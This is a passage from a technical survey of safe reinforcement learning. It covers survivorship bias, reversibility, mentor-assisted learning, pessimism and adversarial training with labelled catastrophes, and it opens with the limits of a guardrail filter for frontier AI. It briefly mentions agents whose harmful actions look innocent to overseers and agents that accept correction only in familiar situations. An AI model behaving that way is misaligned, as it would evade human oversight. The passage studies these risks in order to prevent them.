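They argue that the first number should be tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the filter misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. However, a predictor that systematically underestimates one kind of harm could make all of them for the same reason. The researchers say that the calculation is only an illustration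 and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also say that neither number can be computed directly in practice, and that tests could disprove a claim that the fraction is small but not prove it.

The theorem leaves much of the earlier problem of approximation error unsolved, because it does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also has to assume that the combined risk from answers that individually pass the filter is acceptable. The researchers suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

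In LawZero's announcement of the paper, its research director, Iulian Serban, called the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The paper makes a narrower claim about a single predictor, and its argument does not extend to attacks by malicious users or to agents built on top of that predictor. It also specifies what the system that prepares the training data must achieve, but does not provide a finished algorithm for it.

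## Learning which actions are catastrophic without trying them

An agent that learns only from its own experience has no record of its own fatal mistakes, because it survived every transition in its memory. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each set out to cross the bridge 300 times, and a crash destroys both the robot and its memory. About two of them will finish, and each will wrongly conclude from its clean record that the risk of a crash is below 1% per crossing. The operator can tell that the risk is higher by counting the roughly 998 wrecks.

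Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this problem in AIXI, an idealised learning agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. No real computer could run AIXI, but one can prove theorems about how it would behave. In its models, the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing more:

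probability of death = 1 − Σ P(next observation | history, action)

If a robot crossing a bridge has a 0.98 probability of arriving safely, the missing 0.02 is its probability of death. An agent that maximises its expected reward provably behaves exactly as if death were an absorbing state with a reward of 0. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, but the best if the scale is shifted so that all rewards are negative. In the second case, an agent that knows its environment will seek death.

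Every risky environment has a safe counterpart, in which the catastrophe is removed and the probabilities of the remaining outcomes are scaled up to sum to 1. Each time the agent survives a step, the odds of the risky environment against the safe one are multiplied by the probability of surviving that step in the risky environment. If the odds start out even, surviving 300 crossings at 2% risk each reduces the probability of the risky environment to about 0.2%. The more dangerous the action, the faster an agent that survives it becomes confident that it is safe. If the bridge destroyed half of the robots that used it, ten safe crossings would reduce the odds to 1 in 1,024.

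Each of these updates is correct by Bayes' rule, but only the agent's death could count as evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step approaches zero whatever the true risk is. This is a limited concern because the result applies only if the agent stays alive, and at a constant risk of 2% per step, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 1 in 600 million.

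An agent changes its belief about a risk only by taking that risk. If it never jumps off a cliff, the environment where jumping is catastrophic and the one where it is safe produce the same observations, so the agent's relative odds for the two don't change. The agent can therefore keep a justified fear of cliffs forever, but only if it started with that fear.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) argues that every learning method needs such a head start. In one environment, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, and action b leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before its first choice, so every method does badly in at least one of them. Most theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or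 that the agent can start again after falling into one. Kosoy points out that algorithms built on the second assumption eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

### Keeping a way back

An agent that doesn't know which states are fatal can still refuse to go anywhere it might not return from. This is the idea behind the δ-safe policies of Moldovan and Abbeel, under which an agent recalled at a random time can get home with probability at least δ. The agent has a belief about the transition probabilities, and the condition averages over that belief:

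there is a return policy such that E[Pr(the agent gets home from wherever the recall finds it)] ≥ δ

The condition requires a single return policy for all the models the agent considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel's second counterexample shows why. A rover can drive into a canyon with an upper and a lower exit. One exit leads home and the other to a place the rover can't leave, and the rover assigns equal probability to each arrangement. Both models contain a way home, so the canyon would count as perfectly safe under a rule that required only that a way home exist in each model. But the rover doesn't know which exit leads home, so it has a 50% chance of getting home whichever it takes.

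The same difficulty makes the condition hard to check. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that checking it is NP-hard by turning a standard logic puzzle into an agent's journey home. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three statements such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one statement in every clause true. In the journey, each clause is a stage with three doors, and a door is open only if its statement is true. The agent considers every assignment equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast general method for checking safety would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

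Their practical algorithm, which uses the average model with the correction for uncertainty described earlier, has two steps:

1. Find the policy with the best guaranteed chance of getting home from each state.
2. Find the policy that explores most, subject to a limit on how far the average guaranteed chance of return may fall.

A linear program can solve both problems, but the correction makes the agent more cautious than necessary. In one of their grid worlds, the agent can step down to the east, and it can get back at four of the five possible heights of a square it hasn't seen. The true chance of return is 0.8, but the correction lowers the guaranteed figure to 0.6, so an agent that requires at least a 0.7 chance of return would stay where it is.

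In the Mars simulation, Moldovan and Abbeel ran the rover for 15,000 steps at several safety levels and measured how much it reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it got stuck. In random grid worlds, agents with a safety requirement also explored more of the map than agents without one. This is good evidence that safety requirements don't always reduce performance, although the table also shows that, among agents with a requirement, those with a looser one performed better.

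The figure of 0.98 applies to each plan, not to the whole journey. The algorithm replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as home, so it can accept a new 2% risk each time, like an agent that obeys a threshold on one-step risk.

The rover also starts with a map made from orbit and information about which slopes it can climb, and it can observe the ground ahead before driving onto it. Without a belief that connects what it observes to the outcomes of actions it hasn't tried, it would have no basis for rating one slope as more dangerous than another.

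Reversibility is also not quite the same as safety. The delivery robot never leaves the goal once it arrives, so the rule would treat a successful delivery like a crash unless the designer also counted the goal as home. A robot that knocks someone over on the way may still be able to return to its depot.

### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it the action they would take in the current situation. In each round the agent receives an input and either acts or asks. The payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. In the terms used here, it is 1 minus the one-step risk. The payoffs are multiplied, because surviving the whole run means surviving every round:

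probability of no catastrophe = payoff₁ × payoff₂ × … × payoff_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Learning theory usually requires only that the average regret per round approach zero, which is too weak here because small risks add up. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the agent asks the mentor in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

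The agent never observes its payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns only from the mentor's answers, which removes the survivorship problem because the agent's own survival doesn't affect what it learns.

The agent can apply an answer from the mentor in new situations only if similar situations call for similar actions, an assumption Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, if the agent uses the mentor's action for input x′ on input x, the payoff differs from that of the right action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

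Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds, there are problems where the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never does.

Their construction divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk and the other has a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

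Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L = 1. At least 9,000 sections get no question, and the agent has to guess there. About 450,000 of its choices will be wrong, each with an average risk of 0.000025. These risks add up to 11.25, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The number of sections must be chosen carefully. If there were a million, each mistake would carry so little risk that the agent would have about an 88% chance of surviving. The agent could ask once in every section if there were only a few hundred.

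The positive theorem excludes such patternless mentors by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is not too rich. One version of the theorem requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of actions. In the example above, this number grows with the number of sections. This version also assumes that the inputs are partly random, so that they can't concentrate on the hardest cases. The other version lets an adversary choose the inputs but has a stricter requirement, a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make. In both cases, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking approach zero.

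The delivery robot example shows a gap in this model. The regret compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so the comparison starts from whatever position the robot has already reached. Suppose the mentor would take the bridge, but the robot takes the ramp, goes fast and enters the slide. The robot runs no immediate risk before the slide, and in the slide the mentor would crash too, so the robot's regret is zero.

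*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by extending the method to MDPs with irreversible transitions. It starts the mentor and the agent in the same state and compares the rewards each collects on its own path. Under this comparison, an agent in the slide does badly compared with a mentor who crossed the bridge.

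The algorithm builds on a default learner that tries to predict the mentor's action and would work well if mistakes were harmless. Before following the default learner's proposal, the agent does the following:

1. It looks through the unfamiliar states in which it has already asked for help and the mentor took the proposed action.
2. It measures the distance from the current state to the nearest of these.
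3. If the distance is above a threshold ε, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The default learner limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity threshold limits the excess risk from each one. If the learner makes R mistakes on average, the total excess risk is at most L × ε × R. With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and 50 mistakes, this bound is 0.05. A lower threshold reduces the excess risk each mistake can add but requires more questions.

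Plaut and colleagues then prove that an agent that avoids catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Because the agent never sees its payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, even one chosen afterward. One can therefore treat any set of states as the catastrophe, including the slide. An agent that avoids every such set about as well as the mentor must visit much the same states, and if it also takes nearly the same actions there, it earns nearly the same reward. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states with irreversible transitions and no restarts.

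The guaranteed rate of asking falls very slowly. If a state is described by n numbers, the rate after T steps is roughly proportional to T to the power −1/(2n + 2). Cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps when n = 1, and 10²² times as many when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could help a lot, since the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole state space.

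The method also depends on measuring similarity correctly. The paper's example is a spot on an X-ray. A spot of 3.1 mm is normally about as dangerous as one of 3 mm, but if the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would treat an unfamiliar case as familiar. A designer can fix this with a measure that places the two spots far apart, but only after learning about the jump.

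### An adviser who never makes a fatal mistake

An agent that copies its mentor will at best do about as well as the mentor. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can do better, but its adviser has to meet a stricter standard. A "sane" adviser never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. It may otherwise choose at random among the safe actions.

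The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser. At regular intervals, it samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action in the current state. If so, the agent lets the adviser act instead and watches. The agent drops hypotheses once their probability falls below a threshold.

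Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward at every step after reaching the goal and has two hypotheses, one in which the ramp is harmless and one in which it has the slide. The robot wants to take the ramp, but a sane adviser never would under the slide hypothesis, so the robot delegates. If the adviser takes the bridge, the robot learns from this one request that the slide is real, without going near the ramp. A sane adviser would not accept the bridge's 2% risk if the ramp were harmless.

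That lesson depends on the adviser knowing that the bridge has a long-run risk of 0.02 and the ramp at least 0.05. A sensible person who thought the routes about equally safe and alternated between them would not count as sane, and the robot could draw the wrong conclusion from that person's choices.

Kosoy proves a bound on regret, measured as lost discounted reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of 1 − γ, so halving it requires a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), that is 16 times as long. That longer horizon only doubles the bound on the number of requests. But the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses N, at least as fast as N to the power 1.5, which is 1,000 when N is 100. The proof covers only finitely many states and actions.

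The definition of a sane adviser is too demanding when a catastrophe is already on its way. If a dam may burst on any day until someone repairs it, each day of delay loses some long-term value. A sane adviser would therefore already have to be handling the dam in the best possible way, which would leave little need for the agent.

A variant of delegative learning divides the states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is approaching, and safe ones, where somebody has averted it. In dangerous states the adviser may make fatal mistakes at a small rate. The bound on regret grows with that rate and with the time the best policy takes to reach a safe state.

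Suppose that a 30-digit binary password would avert the catastrophe, which otherwise has a 1 in 24 million chance of happening at each step. The adviser nearly always erases a wrong password and sometimes confirms the right one, but can search only by typing digits at random. There are about a billion possible passwords, so the catastrophe will almost certainly happen before the adviser finds the right one. An agent with a short list of candidates can type each one and let the adviser decide whether to confirm it. The adviser only has to recognise a solution, as long as the agent has some other way to find one.

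### Pessimism with a mentor

Kosoy's agent needs an adviser who never makes a fatal mistake. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume almost nothing about the mentor and instead make the agent cautious. Their agent considers a countable set of world-models, which may depend on the entire history. It selects models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across the selected models. Bengio and colleagues use a similar set of plausible models to bound harm, but in Cohen and Hutter's agent the worst case determines the whole policy.

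Extreme caution would keep the agent from learning anything, so at each step it may defer to the mentor. To decide, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts.

In the new-bridge example from the previous section, theory A (a crash risk of 0.001) has a probability of 0.98 and theory B (a risk of 0.2) has 0.02. Suppose that crossing is worth its probability of success, staying parked is worth 0.85, and the agent knows that the mentor would cross. With β = 0.99 both theories count, so crossing has a worst-case value of 0.8 and the agent stays parked if it acts on its own. To value the mentor's policy, it draws a theory, usually A, which gives a value of 0.999. With a margin drawn evenly between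 0 and 2, the agent defers to the mentor about 7% of the time. After the mentor has crossed safely four times, theory B is unlikely enough to drop out of the set, and the agent crosses on its own.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, one can set β high enough that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent never causes that event to happen for the first time, even if nobody tells the agent which events are bad.

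This is roughly because, for each such event, the agent considers a model that matches the truth until the event happens, as the blue-parcel theory does, and gives no reward afterwards. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps this model in the set and so avoids the event.

The guarantee covers good events as well as disasters, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a new kind of accident may also avoid a new kind of success. It stops applying to an event once that event has happened, so if the mentor crashes on a bridge, only the agent's ordinary caution protects against another bridge crash. Like the harm bounds, the guarantee requires the true environment to be among the models. Calculating the posterior is also intractable in general.

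Cohen and Hutter distinguish a mentor who acts from a supervisor who watches and intervenes. Some disasters require a long, complicated sequence of actions that a person would be very unlikely to perform by accident, but might well fail to recognise when an agent carries it out.

### Labelled catastrophes

Designers can also show the agent catastrophes that never happened. *Learning with catastrophes* (paulfchristiano, 2019), an essay the AI researcher Paul Christiano first published in 2016, assumes that training has access to an "oracle" that can examine any transcript of observations and actions, real or invented, and decide whether it is catastrophic. A person could be the oracle for a weak system, but if a system's harmful actions may look innocent to a person, the oracle would have to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system. The agent cannot consult the oracle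 while acting, and one real catastrophe counts as complete failure.

With unlimited computation, the designer could teach the agent to avoid catastrophes by running it in every possible environment before each real episode. If any transcript is catastrophic, the designer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts again. The process ends if the agent learns competently. The search is infeasible in practice because an environment that sends one of two signals at each of 100 steps can produce about 10³⁰ different sequences.

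The essay therefore proposes replacing the search with an adversary, a second learning system that plays the part of the environment and is rewarded for provoking catastrophes. The agent may begin a real episode only after it has played N games in a row without a catastrophe. If N is 1,000, we can be 95% confident that this adversary succeeds in fewer than about 0.3% of games. That bound doesn't cover situations the adversary has not learned to create. Christiano writes that the approach has serious problems and that he doesn't think it can work on its own.

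The method also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah objects that this is a strong assumption. If the oracle judges only by outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environment produces the catastrophe regardless of the agent's actions. The delivery robot, for example, can crash on either route, so the assumption can hold for it only if the oracle excuses a crash on the bridge as bad luck after a reasonable decision.

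Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that the essay already provides for this, since a transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. Shah answered that somebody still has to explain how the oracle would judge this. He added that an agent trained this way would learn to avoid only catastrophes it could have foreseen, which is a weaker guarantee than never letting one happen. This objection seems right, though it applies to some extent to every method that relies on human judgement.

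Shah also questioned whether such training is needed, because an agent that accepts human correction should know enough to avoid obvious disasters. Wei Dai replied that without training for the worst case, an agent might accept correction in familiar situations but behave quite differently in new ones, and Shah agreed.

Another commenter, avturchin, proposed training a second model to predict the oracle's verdicts, so that the agent could check its plans while acting. This would be an action filter with a learned estimate of risk. The agent would also reject any plan, such as drifting a car between two pedestrians, that a small change would make catastrophic. This would be sensible, since a plan that passes only in one exact form may have passed because the predictor was wrong.

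### What each method takes from outside

| Method | Source of information about danger | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-safe exploration | A belief about the dynamics that covers places not yet visited | Each plan leaves a way home with probability at least δ | Forbids useful actions that cannot be undone |
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | A mentor's actions and a measure of similarity | Nearly the mentor's performance, with ever rarer questions | Far too many questions when states are complex |
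| Delegation (Kosoy) | An adviser who never makes a fatal mistake, and a finite list of hypotheses | Nearly optimal reward | Few real advisers meet the standard |
| Pessimism (Cohen and Hutter) | A set of models that includes the truth, and a mentor | Probably never the first to cause a given event | Intractable, and also blocks unprecedented successes |
| Labelled catastrophes | An oracle that judges invented transcripts | None for the practical version | Misses what the adversary doesn't find |

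The methods also differ in when they need the information. A designer can collect a map or a set of labelled transcripts before the agent starts, but a mentor has to answer while the agent waits. According to Moldovan and Abbeel, a signal between Earth and the Mars rover they modelled is delayed by 16.6 minutes, during which the rover could drive about 20 metres.
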